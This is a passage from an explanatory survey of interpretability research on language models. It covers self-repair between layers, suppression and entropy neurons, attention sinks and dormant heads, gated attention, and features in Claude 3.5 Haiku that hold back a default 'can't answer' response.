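If self-repair is partly the release of existing opposition, components should also oppose each other in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found such opposition between neighbouring layers in five of seven model families, though not in GPT-2 or Phi. They measured the cosine similarity between the directions in which neighbouring layers write, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. The average was about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones.

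*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) suggests that the suppression may be a side effect of how MLP neurons are gated. In many newer models, each MLP neuron has a gate that controls how much of its input passes through. A closed gate lets through a small negative multiple of the input rather than exactly zero. Most of the neurons write in roughly the direction they read, so when their gates are closed, they subtract a little of what they read. Together, these subtractions shrink whatever the MLP reads.

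In all ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested, the MLP shrank the previous layer's actual output less than output taken from the same layer at a different word. We would expect the opposite if the next layer were rejecting particular features. The researchers also continued training a small Qwen model while gradually removing the negative part of the gate function. The average similarity between neighbouring layers rose from −0.184 to 0.021, compared with −0.170 after the same training with the gate function unchanged.

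Cancellation between layers is therefore weak evidence for suppressors with specific targets. General shrinkage should produce some self-repair by itself, because removing any component's output also removes the subtraction it would have caused. This explanation doesn't apply to the negative heads in GPT-2 small, because that model has no gated MLPs and those heads lower the scores of particular words.

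### What ablation gets wrong

Ablation understates the direct contribution of a component whose output a later suppressor partly cancels. McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, removal did less damage than the loss of the direct contribution alone would cause, even though removal can also disrupt later layers. In the invented example, the copier writes 3 but the model's output depends on it for only 2, and neither number is simply the correct measure of the copier's importance.

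A circuit without suppressors or backups can also pass the usual test. Wang and colleagues built a simpler version of their circuit without the negative or backup heads. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the complete circuit's. But when they removed groups of heads from both the simpler circuit and the full model, the full model did much better because it still had the backups.

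Rushing and Nanda think the damage to circuit research is limited. Researchers mostly need to know whether a component matters, and the important ones usually stand out even after partial repair. Borderline components are more likely to be missed. They recommend either holding normalisation fixed or avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs normalisation the most.

Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by measuring the effect of removing each head, both in the intact model and after removing the name movers. They then rank heads by how much the effect increases. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. To use their method, a researcher must already know which components to remove first. In twelve tests on other groups of heads, its scores correlated only weakly with measured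 repair (average rank correlation 0.12).

Ahmad and colleagues also point out that ablation methods remove different amounts of signal. Setting a neuron to zero or to its average corresponds to a different value of λ on each prompt. The same ablation may remove half of the relevant signal on one prompt and reverse it on another, so some of the variation in self-repair may come from the method.

### Disabling one part may not be enough

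Removing the component that produces a behaviour may change the behaviour very little. In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing them separately. Removing a suppressor can also have little effect if another one acts on the same target, as head 11.10 does when head 10.7 is missing. But removing one suppressor, head 8.9 in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, had a large effect.

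Proportional suppressors also partly cancel any increase in a target's output. If an engineer doubles the invented copier's output from 3 to 6, the suppression doubles too, and the net effect rises by 2 instead of 3. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this kind of correction may help explain why steering often requires turning a feature up to extreme levels, though they did not test this directly.

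## Neurons that lower groups of words or overall confidence

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers one word at a time, sometimes along with close relatives such as its plural. Some neurons in a model's last layers lower a whole class of words, such as every year or every token that contains an open parenthesis. Others lower the model's confidence in all its predictions. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found both kinds in five versions of GPT-2 medium, which Stanford trained from different random starting weights.

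To find out whether separately trained models develop the same neurons, they compared every neuron's activity across the five models on 100 million tokens. In one of the models, only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons had close counterparts in the other four. In the later layers, almost all of these shared neurons raised or lowered the scores of a recognisable group of words.

### Finding them from the weights

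Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix gives its direct effect on every token's logit, without running the model on any text. Gurnee and colleagues sorted neurons by the distribution of these effects. A prediction neuron raises a small, coherent set of tokens and leaves most others almost unchanged, while a suppression neuron lowers such a set. A partition neuron divides the vocabulary in two, for example by raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering those that don't.

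Two statistics pick out the prediction and suppression neurons automatically. If x is the effect on a token, μ is the average effect and σ is the standard deviation, then

skew = average of ((x − μ) / σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((x − μ) / σ)⁴

Kurtosis is high when a neuron affects a few tokens far more than the rest, and the sign of the skew shows whether the neuron raises or lowers those tokens. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. The neurons in this table are invented.

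| Effect on the vocabulary | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers 1% of tokens by 1 | −9.8 | 98 |
| Raises 1% of tokens by 1 | 9.8 | 98 |
| Lowers half of the tokens by 1, raises the other half by 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last neuron is a partition neuron, which these two statistics would miss. Partition neurons stand out by the variance of their effects instead.

Across the layers, the researchers found that prediction neurons became increasingly common from about the middle of the model onwards, followed by a sudden shift towards suppression neurons at the very end. All five GPT-2 models showed nearly the same pattern. GPT-2's tied embeddings could have caused it, so the researchers repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which don't tie their embeddings, and got largely the same result. They suggest that the late layers first build up a prediction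 and then sharpen or calibrate it. Suppression neurons might also explain why late MLPs lowered the leading answer in McGrath and colleagues' experiments.

### Active when the suppressed word is right

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they lower than when it doesn't. For example, a neuron that lowers the probability of years tends to be active just before a token like "1970". The researchers guess that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain.

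Some arithmetic shows why this could help. Suppose the rest of the model gives years a combined probability of 0.90. If a neuron lowers every year's logit by 1, the odds of a year fall from 9 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.77. The loss then rises by 0.16 when a year comes next and falls by 0.84 when something else does, so the neuron improves the average loss as long as a year follows less than about 84% of the time. If a year follows 80% of the time, the neuron improves the average loss even though it usually lowers the probability of the correct word.

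The models had several prediction neurons and several suppression neurons for the same class of words. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons form an ensemble. Each neuron's estimate of whether a year comes next has partly independent errors, so the sum of the estimates is more accurate than any one of them.

This reading is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers observed when the neurons were active but did not test whether removing them made the model less well calibrated. They also list other possible explanations for the apparent duplicates. Some may be left over from earlier in training, and some may share only their most common trigger while responding to different rare ones. Very few of the neurons had nearly identical weights, which fits either an ensemble or different rare triggers.

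### Lowering confidence through the final normalisation

Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps large weights is probably useful. Neuron 23.945 in one of the GPT-2 medium models had the 15th largest weights of any neuron in the model, yet its direct effect on the logits varied less from token to token than that of any other neuron. It is in the last layer, so it can't be passing information to a later component.

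Gurnee and colleagues use the term "entropy neuron" for a neuron that raises the entropy of the output through the final normalisation. The neuron lengthens the residual stream vector in a direction to which the unembedding matrix gives little weight, so the normalisation shrinks all the logits.

Large weights matter here because a vector added at right angles to the stream doesn't lengthen it much unless the vector is long. Adding a vector half as long as the stream increases the total length by only 12%. To double the length, and so halve the logits, the added vector has to be about 1.7 times as long as the stream. This table shows the effect of halving the invented logits from the first section, where "love" has 4, "war" has 3 and "peace" has 1.

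| | love | war | peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Original probability | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Halved logit | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| New probability | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Change in loss if this word comes next | +0.26 | −0.24 | −1.24 |

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order. The loss rises a little if the model's top prediction is right and falls a lot if an unlikely word is right. Researchers have proposed the same kind of hedging for the negative heads, but here it applies to the whole vocabulary.

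Gurnee and colleagues tested the mechanism by fixing the neuron's activity at increasingly high values and comparing it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. The normalisation's divisor and the entropy both rose sharply, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed.

They also found that neuron 22.2882 does the reverse. It writes in almost the opposite direction to neuron 23.945 (cosine similarity −0.886), and raising its activity made the divisor smaller and the model more confident. A similar pair in GPT-2 small was even more closely opposed. The researchers suggest that a model may keep one or more general directions for uncertainty, which such neurons push up or down.

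Raising the entropy neuron's activity sometimes lowered the entropy instead, and the researchers concluded that the true mechanism may be more complicated. One possible explanation, which they did not test, is that the neuron's effect depends on what earlier components have written to the stream. If the stream already contains −2 units along the neuron's direction, adding 1 unit leaves −1, which makes the stream shorter and the model more confident.

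### What entropy neurons do in ordinary text

Forcing a neuron to unusual values shows what it can do, but the model may not use it that way. Later in 2024, Stolfo and colleagues studied the neurons at their natural levels of activity. They replaced each neuron's activity with its average and measured how much the loss changed, then repeated this with the normalisation's divisor held at its original value. Holding the divisor made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small, but for six entropy neurons it removed a large part of the effect on the loss, and in some cases most of it.

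They also explained how a large vector can have so little direct effect on the logits. The residual stream in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of them to almost zero. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into those dozen. It is surprising that the model has such dimensions, since they could be used to tell words apart. Dropout may encourage them to form. In two versions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in whether training used dropout, the one trained with it had a more clearly defined set of these dimensions.

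Normalisation accounts for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma, where most of the effect must arise some other way.

Stolfo and colleagues studied neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 small most closely. When they capped its activity at its average, the loss fell slightly where the model had been right and rose where it had been confidently wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly expected "Mes" to continue with "otherapy", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss from this mistake. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B behaved the same way.

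Neuron 11.2378 has its largest known effect on repeated text. The researchers took 100 tokens of web text and repeated them, which makes the model very confident during the second copy because induction heads can predict each next token from the first copy. When they capped the neuron at its average level from the first copy, entropy during the second copy dropped by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less confident. Capping two other entropy neurons slightly raised entropy instead.

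This experiment also gives unusually good evidence about what triggers the neuron. Stolfo and colleagues forced induction heads to attend only to the first token, which stops them from detecting the repeat. Restricting head 5.1 alone greatly reduced the neuron's activity. When they also restricted heads 5.5 and 6.9, the activity fell almost to its level in the first copy. The induction heads therefore help activate a neuron that reduces the confidence they create.

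### Pulling down the common words

Stolfo and colleagues found another type of neuron that regulates confidence, which they named the token frequency neuron. It changes each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of that token's frequency in the training text, so it either raises common tokens and lowers rare ones or does the reverse. Token frequencies are a sensible fallback when a model has little other information, and the researchers confirmed that the output of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model moves closer to these frequencies as the model becomes less certain.

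Neuron 23.417 in that model pushes the output towards these frequencies and makes it less confident by lowering common words and raising rare ones. According to the researchers, the model tends to predict common words more often than they occur, so lowering them brings its output closer to the actual frequencies. Unlike an entropy neuron, a token frequency neuron can change which word ranks first, because its effect differs from word to word.

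### Gated neurons can reverse their effect

The neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia have one input vector, and their activity is either positive or close to zero. A neuron that writes against years therefore lowers them whenever it is strongly active. Most newer models use gated neurons, which have two input vectors. The neuron passes its reading along the gate vector through a function such as Swish and multiplies the result by its reading along the other vector:

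activity = Swish(gate reading) × input reading

Swish(t) is t / (1 + e^(−t)), which is slightly negative when t is below zero. The table shows an invented neuron whose output vector points against the word "again".

| Gate reading | Input reading | Activity | Effect on "again" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.52 | Lowers it |
| 2 | −2 | −3.52 | Raises it |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | Raises it slightly |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 | Lowers it slightly |

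The output vector alone no longer shows whether such a neuron is a suppressor. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built GLUScope, a tool that displays example texts for each of the four sign combinations, because some neurons behave quite differently in each.

In an earlier paper, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025), the same researchers compared what gated neurons read with what they write in 12 models from families including Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen. An enrichment neuron writes roughly in the direction of its input vector, and a depletion neuron writes roughly against it. Enrichment neurons dominated the early-middle layers of every model, while the last layers tended towards depletion. GPT-2 has the reverse arrangement, with most of its depletion neurons in the earlier layers, so findings about neuron locations in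 older models may not apply to newer ones.

Only one of the 410 neurons in OLMo-7B that Gerstner and Schütze labelled as suppression neurons was a depletion neuron. Another 206 wrote along or against the direction their gate reads, with an unrelated input vector, and 203 wrote in a direction that matched neither the gate nor the input vector. So about half of these neurons use their gate to read the direction of the words they affect. When the gate is open, the sign of the input reading determines whether they raise or lower those words.

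These counts are rough because the researchers had to guess each neuron's usual sign from the angle between its gate and input vectors, a method they describe as not very trustworthy. For example, this method would label neuron 31.9634 a prediction neuron for "again", but its strongest activity lowers "again", often at punctuation where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead". When "again" is a plausible next word, such as after "once", the gate value is slightly negative and the neuron weakly raises "again". The same method labelled 1,319 neurons in OLMo-7B as prediction neurons, three times as many as it labelled suppression neurons. Both types are mostly in the final layers, as in GPT-2, but the sharp shift towards suppression at the very end remains unconfirmed in gated models.

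Gerstner and Schütze found two entropy neurons in OLMo-7B, both of the depletion type. Based on their weights, these neurons would shrink whatever the residual stream contains along their direction, which should reduce the stream's norm and make the model more confident. The study included no ablations, so this remains a prediction.

Sorting neurons by their weights can also mislead about a layer's overall effect. Dam and Gopalakrishnan, who traced much of the cancellation between layers to closed gates, found that 62% to 83% of gates were closed at any given token. In seven of their ten gated models, closed gates accounted for all of the average weakening, because the effects of neurons with open gates cancelled out. Most of that weakening came from neurons whose weights would strengthen what they read if their gates were open.

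### Models that run the same layers repeatedly

Some recent models loop, running the same block of layers several times before producing a token. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, counted prediction and suppression neurons in several of these models and found that they were distributed across layers similarly to those in ordinary models. Most of the looped models keep a few final layers that run only once, and the neurons tend to be in those layers.

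Ouro, a 1.4-billion-parameter model, runs all 24 of its layers four times and has no separate final layers, so its prediction and suppression neurons are inside the repeated block. At the start of each later pass, the early layers turn the stream from a next-word guess back into a less word-like form. A suppression neuron in Ouro therefore writes into further computation on the first three passes and close to the output only on the last. Its weights are the same on every pass, so they can't show whether it acts by output suppression or upstream inhibition, and Blayney and colleagues did not test what it does on the earlier passes.

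### A dial on the output

An entropy neuron that acts purely through normalisation never changes the ranking of words, so it can't be an off-switch for a model that always outputs its top-ranked word. If the model samples its words, the neuron changes how often each one appears. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to raising the temperature, a setting that divides all the logits by a chosen number before sampling. Developers can already adjust the temperature from outside the model, so controlling an entropy neuron would give them little new power over what the model does.

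The neuron could still be a useful gauge of uncertainty, but only about the next token. A model can be unsure how to word a claim and still make the same claim every time. Stolfo and colleagues measured confidence in the next token and left question answering and reasoning for future work.

Suppression neurons have more influence over content, since lowering one class of words can make another class more likely than it. But they act late, after earlier layers have already computed the prediction, and several neurons raise or lower the same class. Strengthening a neuron that lowers years might make a model write fewer years as numerals. It would not remove the model's information about when something happened, so the model could still write "the late sixties".

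## Attention heads that switch themselves off

Some neurons act earlier than suppression neurons and turn down a whole attention head. They can do this because many heads have a resting state in which they read from the first token and write almost nothing.

### Why a head needs a way to do nothing

Because softmax makes attention weights sum to one, a head that copies names must attend to some token even when the text contains no names. In such cases, many heads attend to the first token, which in many models marks the beginning of the text. Researchers use the term "attention sink" for a token that attracts heavy attention regardless of its meaning.

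In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. By that measure, 77% of the heads in GPT-2 XL had a sink, compared with 92% in Llama 2 7B and 99% in Llama 3 8B. In Llama 3 8B, the figure was still 91% on random strings of tokens, and training the model to chat hardly changed it.

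A head can attend to the first token with little effect because it writes only a short vector from that token. In one GPT-2 medium model, Gurnee and colleagues found that the median head's vector from the first token is 19.4 times shorter than its average for other tokens. The vector is also the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about the text.

Suppose a head splits its attention between the first token and one other token, and writes a vector of length 1 when it attends only to the other token. The table uses the median head's ratio for the first token.

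| Attention on the first token | Length written from the other token | Length written from the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.026 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.051 |

When the first token's share of attention rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the head's output from the rest of the text falls tenfold. The head's total output would also fall tenfold if the first token contributed nothing. With the median ratio, however, about half of the output that remains at 0.95 is the fixed vector from the first token, so the head is nearly off but still adds a small constant.

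The S-inhibition heads in the name task also change where other heads attend, but the redirected heads then copy a different name. By contrast, a head whose attention moves to the first token copies almost nothing.

### Neurons that turn a head down

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that control this. They scored each pair of a neuron and a later head by how well the neuron's output, once turned into a query, matches the first token's key:

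h = (W_Q w) · k

where w is the neuron's output vector scaled to length 1, W_Q is the head's query matrix and k is the first token's key. If h is positive, the neuron's activity raises the head's attention to the first token and shrinks its output. If h is negative, the neuron makes the head more active.

Raising the first token's attention weight from 0.5 to 0.95 takes only a small change in its attention score. The odds go from 1:1 to 19:1, so the score has to rise by the natural logarithm of 19, about 2.9, if the other scores stay the same. The change is smooth, so the head can be turned down gradually, almost to zero.

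For head 0 in layer 5, the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 was neuron 3594. Gurnee and colleagues removed this neuron's contribution from the head's input at the current token but left it in place for every other component. They used only tokens from the second half of each text, because early tokens have few others to attend to. Where the neuron had been active, removing its contribution made the head attend less to the first token and increased the head's output. They call neuron 3594 an attention deactivation neuron and give five more examples of neurons that turn heads down or up.

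This is direct evidence about the target, but the experiment didn't show what kind of text activates the neuron. It also measured the head's output, not the model's predictions.

A deactivation neuron adds to an existing preference for the first token. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces this preference in GPT-2 small. Every query contains a fixed bias. The first MLP turns the encoding of the first position into a vector with a few very large entries, and the key weights line those entries up with the bias. This raises the first token's attention score whatever the current word is. The table shows the attention from later tokens to the first position, averaged over all layers except the first three and the last.

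| Change to GPT-2 small | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| First token's word embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| First token given the second token's position encoding | 0.017 |
| Key weights for the three largest entries set to zero | 0.367 |
| Key weights for three random entries set to zero | 0.563 |

Heads in GPT-2 small are therefore off almost by default, and a head becomes active when something in the text outweighs the advantage that query biases give the sink. Sinks also form in models without query biases, so they must arise in another way there. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that a method for removing sinks in one architecture may not work in another.

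### What makes a dormant head active

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, call a head dormant when it adds little to the residual stream and active when it adds a lot. They first studied a one-layer model on an artificial task. Most characters depended only on the previous one, but after a trigger ("t", "e" or a space), the next character had to copy the one before the trigger. The model's single head attended to the first token except at triggers, where it attended to the character to copy. Removing the head ruined the copying but did not affect the rest of the task.

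They then found a similar head in Llama 2 7B. Head 25 in layer 16 is active on code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles. Setting its output to zero made the model much worse at predicting code but hardly affected its predictions on Wikipedia.

The trigger can be very narrow. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the first token otherwise. They compare the head to an if-else statement. In their example, the value vector, which the head computes for each token before applying its output weights, was shortest for the first token and longest for the apostrophe.

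In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families to find out how many heads are dormant at a given moment. They tried 12 ways of picking inactive heads for each input, set those heads to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On average, they could remove more than 12% of the heads and keep accuracy within about one percentage point of the original.

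For most models, the best way to find inactive heads was to measure the length of each head's output relative to the outputs of other heads in its layer. Looking only at attention to the first token missed more than 7% of the inactive heads, because a head can also be inactive when it attends to several tokens but writes little from them.

Attention alone can mislead about whether a head is off. When Gu and colleagues gave Llama and Mistral models one token repeated many times, the share of heads with a sink fell to zero. But they also proved that every position in these models then has the same internal vector. A head's output is therefore the same however it spreads its attention, so a head that writes almost nothing from the first token will also write almost nothing from the rest.

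### Why sinks form

The simplest explanation is that a sink is a no-op, an operation that does nothing. Guo and colleagues show how training could produce one. If a head's output makes predictions worse on most tokens, training moves its attention to the token it writes least from. As that token gets more attention, training also shrinks what the head writes from it, which makes it a better place to put attention. In OLMo 7B, they saw the heads in layer 24 come to put at least 90% of their attention on the first token and the full stops, while the value vectors of those tokens shrank well below the others.

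Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks protect a model from over-mixing. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors may become too similar to tell apart. Heads that attend to the first token don't mix anything. The researchers tested Gemma 7B by changing one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when they had removed the beginning marker.

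Information from different tokens mixes more in deeper models and longer texts, so this account predicts stronger sinks in both. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths. The models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks and those trained on longer texts had many, although all the models predicted about equally well. They also found that 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention, compared with 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model.

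These trends are consistent with over-mixing, but they could have other explanations. A longer text also contains more tokens that are irrelevant to a given head, and a larger model may have more specialised heads that are rarely needed. The removal experiment is also inconclusive. In a small model trained with the marker always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, a collapse that could disturb the tokens' vectors in many ways. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the first token can be essential to a model even if many of the heads that attend to it are expendable.

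A third view is that sinks are a by-product of softmax. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, in which each weight lies between 0 and 1 but the weights don't have to sum to 1, and found no sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Sinks may form on the first token because it is the only one that every other token can read, since a token can only attend to itself and earlier tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports that small attention-only networks with this restriction form a sink on the first token even when nothing in their training data favours any position.

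*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax models need the sink for at least one kind of task. The model has to output zero at every token except a trigger, where it has to output the average of the tokens so far. If a softmax head gave noticeable attention to ordinary tokens before the trigger, it would have to write nothing from them to keep its output at zero. But it uses the same learned weights at the trigger, where it has to write their content. So a one-layer model that solves the task almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger. With several layers, the proof guarantees only that some layer does this at some position. A head with ReLU attention, whose attention weights can all be zero, solves the task without a sink.

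The three accounts explain different parts of this behavior. Softmax explains why an inactive head still has to attend to something, and the no-op account explains why it attends to a token from which it writes little. Over-mixing may explain why so many heads need to be inactive, but this account has the weakest evidence of the three.

Some sinks aren't off-switches. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, studied transformers that process images and found two groups of sinks with the same attention pattern. Heads wrote almost nothing when they attended to the first group, which appeared mostly in the early and middle layers. When they attended to the second group, mostly in deeper layers, they added a vector of normal size to every position, which the researchers call a broadcast. Setting a sink's value to zero changed little in the first group and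 a lot in the second. Giving a sink in the first group the value of an ordinary token disrupted the model's final output vectors, so the model depends on those heads writing almost nothing. The same tests on language models would show how many of their sinks are no-ops.

### Explicit gates and null options

If heads use sinks to turn themselves down, a model with a better way to do this shouldn't need them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this at Alibaba's Qwen team. They multiplied the output y of each head by a gate computed from the current token's vector x:

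y′ = y × σ(xW)

W is a learned matrix, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The models in the table have 15 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.467 | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for each entry of a head's output | 0.116 | 0.048 | 5.761 |
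| One gate per head | 0.172 | 0.073 | 5.792 |
| Gates shared by all heads | 0.271 | 0.301 | 5.801 |
| Gates that ignore the current token | 0.335 | 0.364 | 5.917 |
| Gates that can't go below 0.5 | 0.653 | 0.451 | 5.900 |

The sink almost disappeared when each head had its own gate that depended on the current token and could get close to zero. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found the same for gates that depend on the current token and those that don't. The low average gate values are good evidence for the no-op account, because the heads lost their sinks but the model still suppressed most of their output.

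The best-performing version can shrink some entries of a head's output and keep others, so it isn't a single switch. A version with one gate per head is closer to a switch and did almost as well, with only 1.6 million extra parameters.

Most of the improvement in perplexity may have little to do with switching heads off. A gate also makes the head's output a more complex function of its input. When Qiu and colleagues instead normalised each head's output, which can't turn a head off, perplexity fell to 5.847, a drop about two-thirds as large as the best gate's. The gate had a clearer advantage on long texts. After the researchers extended two models to handle 128,000 tokens, the gated one scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark and the ungated one scored 31.7.

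Large activations alone don't explain sinks. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that the sink in Llama 2 7B begins at the layer where the first token's vector suddenly becomes much longer, and suggests that this length triggers the sink. But when Qiu and colleagues gated the value vectors instead of the head's output, their model's largest activations fell from about 1,053 to 125, and the first token still received 29.7% of the attention.

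OpenAI built a null option into the softmax of its two open-weight models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned bias in the denominator, which lets it pay no attention to any token. If sⱼ is the score of token j and b is the bias, the token's weight is

aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^b + Σₖ e^(sₖ))

In an invented head with b = 3 and two tokens that both score 0, the tokens together get 9% of the attention and the rest goes nowhere. If one of them scores 6, they get 95%. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as ordinary softmax attention multiplied by a gate:

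g = σ(log Σₖ e^(sₖ) − b)

This head's output shrinks whenever no token matches its query well. The Qwen gate can reduce a head's output based on anything in the current token's vector, even if an earlier token matches the query perfectly.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that sinks remain in OpenAI's smaller model despite its null option, particularly in the middle layers. The paper suggests this is because the null option writes nothing, so the model still needs the first token to supply a fixed vector when one is useful. Fesser and colleagues saw something similar in image models, where gates eliminated the no-op sinks but increased the number of broadcasting sinks.

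### What the switch controls

A head that attends to the first token is the closest thing a transformer has to a literal off-switch. Its output can fall almost to zero, and the head can be active again at the next token. The trigger is also clear in the apostrophe head.

It is less certain that any one head's dormancy meets the stricter definition, which requires a change in what the model does. Guo and colleagues showed that the code head matters when it is active. To show that its dormancy on Wikipedia text matters, they would have to force it to be active there and see whether the predictions get worse. Fesser and colleagues ran that kind of test, but on image models.

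The switch also acts on a component, which can serve many behaviours. GPT-2 medium uses most of the same heads for tasks involving names and coloured objects, and later heads can make up for one that is missing. Engineers could easily set a head's gate to zero, but they would first need to find a head that serves only the behaviour they want to stop. The code head in Llama 2 isn't that specific, so switching it off to prevent the model from writing malware would probably make the model worse at writing all other software too.

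## Features that hold back a default refusal to answer

The attention heads that switch themselves off each serve many behaviours. A group of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has a role that is much easier to name. These features control whether the model answers a factual question or apologises that it can't. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) concluded in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that apologising is the model's default in conversation. The model answers when other features suppress that default.

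Training a model only to continue text encourages it to guess. When the researchers gave Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without any chat formatting, it continued with "Pickleball", the kind of invention researchers call hallucination. When asked about Batkin's sport in a chat, the same model responded with an apology that it could find no definite record of him. Developers train models to respond this way after the initial training on text, at the same stage as they train them to refuse harmful requests.

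### Features and attribution graphs

To find the features involved, Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder, an auxiliary network trained to reproduce the output of a model's MLPs using very few active features at a time. Their transcoder had 30 million features. Each feature reads the residual stream at a single layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

To analyse a prompt, the researchers replace the MLPs with these features and add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the real output. They keep the attention patterns and normalisation divisors from the model's real run. The direct effect of a feature s on a later feature t is then a simple product:

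effect = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activity of s, and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection from s to t on that prompt. If the connection is negative, s inhibits t, making t less likely to clear its threshold. An attribution graph shows the features as points and the effects as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graphs, typically keeping about a tenth of the points and losing about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

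A graph is only a hypothesis about the model, because the stand-in may reach the same output in a different way from the real model. So the researchers also force groups of features up or down in the real model and check whether its behaviour changes as the graph predicts.

### The default and its release

Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph for the Batkin question back from the first word of the apology. Some sports features pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed harder towards the apology. In other texts, the "can't answer" features are active where an assistant questions a user's premise or says that it lacks information.

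The "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a human and an assistant, so the researchers describe them as on by default. "Unfamiliar name" features strengthen them further. A general feature for first names helps activate the "unfamiliar name" features, so a name apparently counts as unfamiliar unless the model recognises it.

The researchers then asked about Michael Jordan, the basketball player. All the "can't answer" features were now inactive or weaker. Features related to Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibit both the "can't answer" and the "unfamiliar name" features.

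The "can't answer" features hold back an answer by promoting a competing response, "I apologize". The "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features, which lets Haiku answer. This suppression doesn't supply the word "basketball", which comes partly from the Jordan features and partly from a more general path that promotes the names of sports whenever the question mentions sport.

This is upstream inhibition. Recognizing the name is the trigger, the "known answer" and "known entity" features are the suppressors, and the "can't answer" features are the target.

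### Forcing the features up and down

If the graph is right, activating the "known answer" features should make the model answer questions even when it doesn't know the answer. Lindsey and colleagues activated them on the Batkin prompt, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they inhibited the same features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

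Surprisingly, activating the "unfamiliar name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model refuse. This table uses invented numbers to show how the circuit could still produce all these results. In this example, the "can't answer" features activate only when their total input is above 3.

| Prompt | Input from chat format | Input from "unfamiliar name" | Input from "known answer" | Total | "Can't answer" |
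|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | Active |
| Batkin, "known answer" forced up | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 | Off |
| Jordan | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 | Off |
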